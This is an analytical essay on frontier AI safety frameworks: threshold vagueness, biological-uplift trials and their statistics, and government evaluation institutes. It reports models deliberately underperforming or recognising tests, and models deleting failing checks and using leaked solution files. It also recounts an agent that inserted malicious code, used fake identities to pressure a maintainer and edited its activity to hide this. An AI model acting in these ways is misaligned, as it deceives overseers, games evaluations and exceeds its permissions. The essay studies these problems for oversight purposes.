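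Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases: when it has a clear lead with a model past the AI research threshold, and when all its relevant competitors can make a strong safety case and it cannot. The policy does not require a delay if rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which companies agreed not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their threshold.

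In exchange, Anthropic added more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, can demand an outside review. These duties are fairly easy to check, but they only require Anthropic to explain its decisions, which it still makes itself.

Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it likes. On 30 November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. Nobody could have predicted the pause from the new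 policy, though it may have been more cautious than what the old policy would have produced.

OpenAI made a similar trade in April 2025. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version dropped this limit, and that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided over the change. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards, and said its requirements for them were stronger. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

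By August 2026, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company had also started preparing another version of its safety framework.

Google DeepMind's changes mostly went the other way. Its February 2025 framework treated automated AI research as a form of misuse and covered models that deceive their operators only in an "exploratory" section. Version 3.0 has separate thresholds for both and adds one for harmful manipulation. Anthropic had the same immature science to work from and chose to leave persuasive AI out of its 2025 commitments, because it did not understand the capability well enough.

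### What a score of 18% measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. The criteria are a more specific version of an earlier proposal that combined practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI companies. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

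The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who oversees them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 28% |

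Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

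Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores "may be natural" in such a young field. Their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is.

The total score also depends on things other than vagueness. A company with no risk officer loses marks even if its policy is perfectly clear. A framework that said only "We will not release any model that scores above 60% on this test, as run by this laboratory" would be the least vague in the industry, yet it would fail most of the 65 criteria. Marks also depended more on whether commitments were present than on their quality, so a company could collect some marks for covering a subject loosely. The total is best read as a measure of how much of a mature industry's risk management a company has put in writing.

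The scores by area are more useful for explaining the gaps. On governance, the companies' best practices combined score 75%, so at least one company has already made a commitment that the others could copy on most of what the criteria cover. Immature science is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in that area. On analysis, the combined best practices score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysis may still be under development. That seems right, although the score would also be low if the companies were all reluctant to name an acceptable level of risk.

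The study also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. When a company does not publish a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat. Anthropic's retreats are easy to list because it publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Collman and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They wrote in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but the views are their own. The frameworks they reviewed date from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced several of them.

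A company following one of these frameworks lists the dangers it can foresee, sets a threshold for each, and carries on if its tests show that no model has reached one. One criticism of this approach is that the list is bound to be incomplete. The tests can also only establish the least that a model can do, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. On this view, a company that carries on anyway is assuming that everything it missed adds up to an acceptable risk, and none of the frameworks gives an estimate of that risk or a limit on it.

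They illustrate the habit of treating a company's test result as a fact about the model by inserting the missing words into company sentences. Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", which they change to models that "we assess to pose risks of severe harm".

They contrast this with nuclear power, where an operator can legally run a plant only if it understands the underlying mechanisms deeply and has enough redundant protection to often recover from even several unprecedented failures. They also cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They want AI companies to do the same, even if the number is a guess, and suspect that companies don't because an honest figure would alarm investors and legislators.

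The usual defense of vague standards is that precise promises made this early would be wrong, or that companies would drop them. Anthropic's record supports both claims. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive independently, but a year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It also missed its three-month testing deadline by three days, and some of its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy required. The company concluded that it needed "more flexibility", and by 2026 it considered fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid".

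However, the same record also shows that precise commitments make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because it had promised a date, whereas a commitment to act "as appropriate" sets no deadline to miss.

The reply also overlooks that Collman and colleagues would accept estimates that change as knowledge improves, not just numbers fixed in advance. They ask that the company publish its estimates, or at least show them to auditors and regulators with the power to halt its work. A company can revise an estimate without breaking a promise. A harder problem for their proposal is that two competent teams' estimates for the same model can differ a thousandfold, so a published figure might depend mostly on which team produced it. Collman and colleagues would probably answer that such a wide range is itself a reason to stop.

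The nuclear comparison has a similar limit. Nuclear rules work because engineers understand reactors, and nobody understands frontier models that well. If companies must understand their models that well before building them, the comparison is an argument against building the models at all, and rewriting a framework would not help. Collman and colleagues would not mind that conclusion, since they consider disaster the most likely result of superintelligent AI. Readers who don't share that view can still accept their narrower point that a company should say how much risk it thinks it is taking.

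### Would formal standards be more exact?

Formal risk-management standards already exist, but companies did not simply adopt them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford and partner institutions, compares five company frameworks with the main standards companies could have adopted, including ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

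The formal standards are stricter about process than company frameworks. They make top management accountable for risk and a separate body responsible for overseeing it. Under these standards, an organisation should justify its risk criteria, search for risks systematically, and connect what it finds to likelihood and severity. Company frameworks often omit these steps. A framework may set a threshold for help with cyberattacks without explaining why it was set there or how much harm a model just below it could do.

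The companies' frameworks name particular dangers and attach tests and responses to them, while the formal standards remain abstract. Some frameworks also provide for outside testing, which risk-management standards rarely mention. The formal standards are slow to change because experts must first reach a consensus and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its policy eight times in less than three years.

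Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, with thresholds that specify the likelihood and severity of harm they represent. That would reveal much of the hidden reasoning, but it would not set a limit on acceptable risk. Under ISO's approach, an organisation judges its risks against criteria it sets itself. A company could in principle follow and document every step of the process and still conclude that a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

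## One threshold worked out: help with biological weapons

Company frameworks differ on many dangers, but their thresholds for biological weapons are nearly identical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the wording used by six members of this industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With small variations, each company sets its threshold at the point where a model significantly helps people with little scientific training obtain, make or use such a weapon.

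Besides thresholds based on compute, capability and risk, the Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, which depend on how much a model would contribute to a scenario such as a non-expert building a weapon. The shared biological threshold combines capability and outcome. The Forum concedes that realistic scenarios are hard to define. It also warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, so it would use the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards.

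### What "significant help" leaves open

An outsider who wanted to apply this threshold would have to settle five questions first. The companies have answered some of them, in different ways.

| Question | Answers in company policies |
|---|---|
| Help for which people? | Anthropic: people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. Google DeepMind: "low to medium resourced actors" |
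| Compared with which tools? | OpenAI: the tools of 2021. Anthropic in 2025: the online resources of 2023. Amazon: whatever is public now |
| With which task? | OpenAI: creating a known biological threat. Amazon: reliably producing and deploying a weapon |
| Measured how? | Mostly left to each round of testing |
| How much help? | "Significant", "meaningful" or "material" |

The choice of people matters because the same information helps some more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool their skills and use the information. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

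The choice of tools to compare a model with can by itself determine whether the model reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is a 10-percentage-point increase in a novice's chance of success, and each new model adds 5 points over the previous one. If testers always compare a new model with the best tools already available, no model ever reaches the limit, even though the novice's chance has risen by 20 points after four models. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year prevents this. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline may become too rigid as the world changes, and treats the right baseline as an open question.

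The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But every participant used a model, so the trial could not show how much better or worse they would have done without one.

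The Forum admits that the word "significant" leaves developers to judge for themselves how much help counts and makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic ran into this problem with a second, higher threshold, which covers help for expert teams making novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, read literally, "many models already" gave such teams "significant help". Anthropic said that this literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind. In June, it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the higher threshold, but it also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the April wording of the threshold.

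Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold among the changes to its policy. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is more specific and harder to reach. Anthropic may only have written down what it meant all along, but an outsider can't tell whether it did that or raised the threshold as its models approached it.

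### Benchmarks and expert panels

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks of biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that if a new model scores lower than one its developers have already judged safe, they can usually stop there. This no longer helps much with the strongest models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for its Mythos 5.1 model, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice would ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes or manage the physical work.

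In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate its answers. This can prove that a model is able to give a particular kind of dangerous answer, but it is weaker as a measurement because the panels are small and their members disagree. Anthropic's experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices. Anthropic noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

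Developers keep inventing harder tests, sometimes before they have decided what result would worry them. OpenAI says of a new test of how much simulated laboratory work its latest model can do alone that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

### The uplift trials of 2025 and 2026

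A controlled uplift trial comes closest to the wording of the threshold. Researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. Three teams published relatively large trials in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used questions and computer work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, most of them at Amazon, had people write attack plans, which experts then graded. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

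| Trial | Participants | Task | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelled on making a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of hard problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Accuracy was 4.16 times as high with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
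| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology | Written plans | No material uplift |

Hong's and Zhang's results appear to contradict each other, even though both teams used models from about the same time. The most likely explanation is that the models were much better at answering questions than at helping a beginner through weeks of physical work. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures across written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and these two trials support that warning.

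Hong's result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and at the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate.

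The trial also tested older models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many people had failed at one important task after the models gave them wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

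Uplift can also grow without any change in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could, and they may learn to get more.

Anthropic has run its own, smaller trials, with the limit set in advance at scores twice as high with the model as without it. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company measured scores 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no margins of error, and with samples this small, both the rise toward the limit and the later drop could be noise.

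### One attempt at exact criteria

Gupta and colleagues went furthest in replacing vague terms with specific rules. Amazon's policy sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a "non-subject matter expert", and they proposed a test for each phrase. In biology, a non-expert is someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. To test for material uplift, the comparison group gets an ordinary search engine, and the planned attack must aim to cause at least 100 casualties.

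Uplift is material if the improvement in at least one of the experts' ratings is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the rating scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both conditions must hold for people who plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to revise a plan they have already written. The experts did not know which plans came from people with a model.

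Only the radiological plans met this test. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases, above a separate limit of 10%, but the plans were not materially better.

Another research team could repeat this study and check the verdict, which would be impossible if the threshold were only a word like "significant". The numbers are still matters of judgement, and some make a finding of danger less likely. Gupta and colleagues required an effect in both kinds of planning. They also applied a correction that makes each comparison less likely to count as statistically significant, because a study with many comparisons will otherwise produce some false alarms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats overlooking a dangerous model as worse than a false alarm. It recommends that researchers also report results without the correction, and recruit enough people to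 have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If they find no significant difference, they should also have to show that any remaining effect is small enough to accept.

This disagreement is about which mistake a society would rather make, so it cannot be settled with statistics. But whoever writes the standard can settle it before anyone runs a trial.

### A trial that comes out in between

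Suppose a regulator rules that a model must not raise a novice's chance of completing some harmless stand-in task by more than 10 percentage points. The developer runs a trial with two groups of 40 people, and 4 people succeed without the model (10%) while 10 succeed with it (25%).

The difference is 15 points, which is over the limit. But with so few people, chance could easily have moved the result. The standard error is

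√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 points, and the 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly −1 to 31 points. The developer can truthfully report "no significant difference", because the interval includes zero. A critic can truthfully reply that the model may have raised the success rate by 31 points. The trial doesn't show that the model is over the limit, and it doesn't show that it is under it either.

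A bigger trial would narrow the interval. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) × (2.8 ÷ gap)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model, and the gap is the distance between the true difference and the value that the researchers want to rule out. The 2.8 gives them an 80% chance of a clear answer at the usual 95% standard.

| What the trial has to show | True success rates | Gap | People per group |
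|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps at all | 10% and 25% | 15 points | about 100 |
| A model that gives no help is under the limit | 10% and 10% | 10 points | about 140 |
| The model is over the limit | 10% and 25% | 5 points | about 870 |
| A very helpful model is over the limit | 10% and 40% | 20 points | about 65 |

Trials of a practical size can therefore show that a very dangerous model is over the limit and that a useless one is under it, but they are unreliable for models near the limit. Testing the model in the example would take about 1,740 people, more than eleven times as many as Hong and colleagues had in what they describe as the largest trial of its kind. If a laboratory could take 150 people at a time for eight weeks, the trial would last almost two years.

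Even a trial of ordinary size is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 between those dates and Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper. A developer that ran such a trial for every model would often get the results after it had replaced the model.

A limit can still be usable when the evidence is this poor if the rule also specifies who has to prove what, because the result is then definite. If the developer must show that the model is below 10 points, the model in the example fails, and the developer has to add safeguards. If a regulator must show that the model is above 10 points, it passes on the same data.

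### Safeguards as a precaution

In 2025 some companies put the burden of proof on themselves. In May, Anthropic provisionally treated Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, although the uplift it had measured was below 2. OpenAI turned on its biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July and for GPT-5 in August, acknowledging each time that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

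Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof an "evidence dilemma". Precaution is attractive to a company that runs its model on its own computers, because it avoids a slow trial with an unclear result and the company can loosen the safeguards later if they prove excessive. A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't have this option, because users can remove the safeguards.

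Acting as a precaution also leaves open whether a model has crossed the threshold, and gives the company less reason to find out. Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question once the protections are in place. In September 2026, more than a year after its first precautionary decision, the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did.

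The safeguards can also hinder medical work, which uses the same knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Anthropic must have concluded that most of the earlier blocks had been stopping harmless work. It also offers two versions of the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use the version with strong biology safeguards, but organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for the other.

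### When a safeguard is strong enough

Once a company assumes that its model is dangerous, the safety of the release depends on whether the safeguards are strong enough, and "strong enough" is as vague as "significant help". Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 include automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights. The company believes that these protections make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible", but it doesn't put a number on "low" or "negligible".

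One way to test a safeguard is to repeat the uplift trial with the safeguard switched on. After Gupta and colleagues got their radiological result, Amazon gave the model further training and updated its content filter. They then repeated the test with the same criteria and no longer found material uplift. This method is useful because it measures the danger and the safeguard's effect in the same unit. But the result depends on how hard the participants try to get around the protections, and a volunteer with only a day may try less hard than a real attacker.

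In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted from mid-2025 models, despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions, not building weapons, so some of what they obtained may have been material that the companies meant to allow.

The more common method is to attack the safeguard directly and count the failures. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to extract forbidden help, and the safeguard blocks all of them. They can then be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who can make 700 independent attempts still has an even chance of getting through at least once. The figure would be much more reassuring if the company closed the attacker's account after the tenth try, and much less so if somebody discovered a kind of attack that the testers had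 not thought of. A usable requirement would therefore have to cover how much time and skill it takes to break the whole system, including the monitoring, and how quickly the company repairs a breach.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) sets a limit in advance on how often a filter may interfere with legitimate biology work. It then chooses the strictest filter setting that stays within that limit with statistical confidence, or reports that no setting does. This rule is exact, and anyone with the test tasks could check it. But it limits interference with legitimate work and accepts whatever risk remains. A regulator concerned with catastrophe would probably want to limit the risk first and then see how useful the model still is.

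To cap the risk, the regulator would need to know how much of it the safeguard must remove. Anterola and colleagues express a safeguard's strength as a multiplier on expected harm, with ordinary public access set at 1. If a model would cause 50 times the acceptable harm with ordinary access, the safeguards must bring the multiplier down to 0.02, a cut of 98%. Their multipliers for cyberattacks are guesses, and they want audits to replace them with data on how often people pass identity checks dishonestly, take over accounts or get around a model's refusals. For biology, they could not start the calculation because they had no defensible estimate of the harm without safeguards.

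### How far the example carries over

An optimistic reading of this work is that precise thresholds are achievable. Amazon's researchers specified the people, the tools, the task, the measurement and the amount of help before they looked at the results. When one domain exceeded the limit, the company added safeguards and tested again. This approach supplies most of the details that company policies omit, and it required no scientific breakthrough. Other companies could publish similar criteria, so immature science cannot be the only reason their policies still use the word "significant".

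Amazon's criteria are not linked to an acceptable level of risk. Nobody knows how many expected deaths correspond to one point on an 11-point scale, and nobody can carry out the plans to find out. Amazon staff also led the study, so there was no independent check on the verdict.

The pessimistic view that biological weapons are the easiest case, and that other thresholds will stay vague for longer, is partly right. The harm is easy to recognise, and specialists have studied it for decades. A human attacker also has to use the model, so researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't.

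A threshold may be easier to set for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues could draw on records of real attacks and on simulated company networks, where a model either completes the break-in or fails. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one such 32-step exercise in two of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the exercise once within a fixed amount of computing, a rule an outside laboratory could apply today. In biology, they found no test that covers the whole process, has the wider research community's trust and is still hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones. There are also almost no modern biological attacks to check an estimate against. They could describe what a future threshold should look like, but they declined to set one.

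Loss of control is harder than either, because an uplift trial cannot measure what a model might do by itself.

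## What government testing institutes agree on and what they cannot yet measure

Finding out what a model might do by itself means running it and studying its behaviour, and several governments have set up institutes that do this. Unlike AI companies, the institutes have no models to sell, so when they cannot agree on how to measure something, commercial interest is less likely to be the reason.

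### A network that took "safety" out of its name

Ten members coordinate this work through a network founded in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK had also renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) that February.

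The new name is accurate, because the members study how to measure AI and leave others to decide how safe AI must be. It also suited governments that were dropping language about risk from their summit declarations around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was made for scientific reasons.

In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points that members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, and match their elicitation to the purpose of the test. They should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, put the main findings in plain language, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

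The members also listed five open questions:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which information to publish and which to withhold
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it

Only some of these questions are scientific. Participants at the San Diego meeting also did not reach consensus on how flexible a report template should be, a question that can be settled without new scientific findings.

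### The first shared document

In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It is advice for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often with a second language model as the judge. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, uplift trials, tests of what a model tends to do, or tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own.

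The members also left out how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows their advice should get a trustworthy score, but no help deciding whether it is alarming.

Some of the advice is specific, such as dividing a test's questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to get a feel for the model, 150 to try out prompts and settings, and the last 46 only for the final score. Tuning the prompts on those 46 as well would inflate the score, because it would partly measure how well the prompts suited those particular questions. But the split leaves few questions for the final score, which makes it imprecise. If the model gets half of the 46 right, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The members call these proportions a rule of thumb, and a much larger test would not need to use such a large share of its questions for tuning.

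Evaluators should also record the exact model version, its host, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on. They should keep complete logs and compare the AI judge's grades with human grades on a sample. They should read transcripts for signs of cheating, since models have looked up answers online, deleted checks they were failing, and found solution files testers had left behind.

This document provides some of the evidence a standard needs but none of its other five parts, and nobody has to follow it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) described a larger plan to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. The network may still do this, since the document is only its first, but AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names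 agents, not thresholds, as the next priority.

### Practices for developers, without a mandate

The UK has also turned to what companies do before a model is finished. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with "appropriate transparency". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. AISI argues that AI has improved faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear during development, before any decision to release a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as guidance on gaps that arise while companies train and evaluate their models.

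AISI adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work out good practice with developers and others, which "could later inform formal technical standards". Developing practices before standards makes sense if nobody yet knows which practices work. But it means the most urgent practices start out voluntary, and AISI gives no date for turning them into standards or requirements. The institute also relies on developers for special access, including to models with some safety filters off, which may make it reluctant to act like a regulator.

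### Incomplete elicitation and models that recognise tests

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring it out. A model might fail to break into a practice network when it can only type one command at a time, then succeed with the same weights once testers give it a place to keep notes and let it retry.

In 2024 AISI was using five methods to draw out what a model could do: better prompts, different settings, extra training, ways around the safeguards, and software tools built around the model. It still thought it was far from drawing out as much as a determined user could. A rule can require testers to put in a certain amount of effort, measured in hours, methods or computing power, but it cannot guarantee that this will be enough to match such a user.

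The problem gets worse if the model can tell that it is being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass, and the result would reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

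An agent can work out who is testing it from clues in the test environment. AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about its surroundings, and blocked all outside network access except a route to the language models it ran on. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The experiment shows that this information was available to the agent, but because AISI had told it to look, it does not show that agents investigate their testers unprompted.

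NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report any case where a model mentions being tested. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, and measuring this awareness remains an open research question.

### Results that change with the budget

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of its attempts. Whether it "can" do the task depends on how many attempts it gets:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
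|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 99% |

One tester could therefore report that the model usually fails and another that it almost always succeeds, without either making a mistake. Models also tend to score higher when they can use more computing power to reason before answering. The same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it.

A standard can handle this by fixing the budget, as Anterola and colleagues do in their proposed threshold for cyberattacks. That makes the result repeatable. But attackers can spend more than the testers did, and the same budget buys more every year, so somebody would have to keep revising the figure.

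### Tests that become too easy

A test saturates when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, reached this point in early 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone.

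METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. The report on them is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Coding and mathematics are fairly easy to score because a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tasks that call for judgement. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff found useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

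These results suggest that the models had real weaknesses in November 2026. The results also depend on what METR's staff consider useful, so another laboratory might grade the same work differently. Testers who use only tasks a computer can grade risk measuring what is convenient instead of what matters, as NAAIMES warns.

This uncertainty would affect a rule based on time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, finds that the speed of progress barely changes under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves are less stable. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the normal spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

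One proposal is that OpenAI should halt when the horizon passes two months. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of two months could really be anything from about four weeks to four and a half months. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says they did on the original plot, the company might halt almost five months too early or too late. Five months is a long time in this field, but a rule with that much error is still much more precise than one with no number.

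In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who required stronger safeguards at every tenfold increase would unknowingly space the steps unevenly.

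### Whether a model's goals are safe

All these tests measure what a model can do. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on what it would try to do, and there is no accepted test for that. The network's document excludes "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Developers also monitor models in use, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

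An accident at AISI shows how hard it is to infer a model's goal, even from a complete record of its actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

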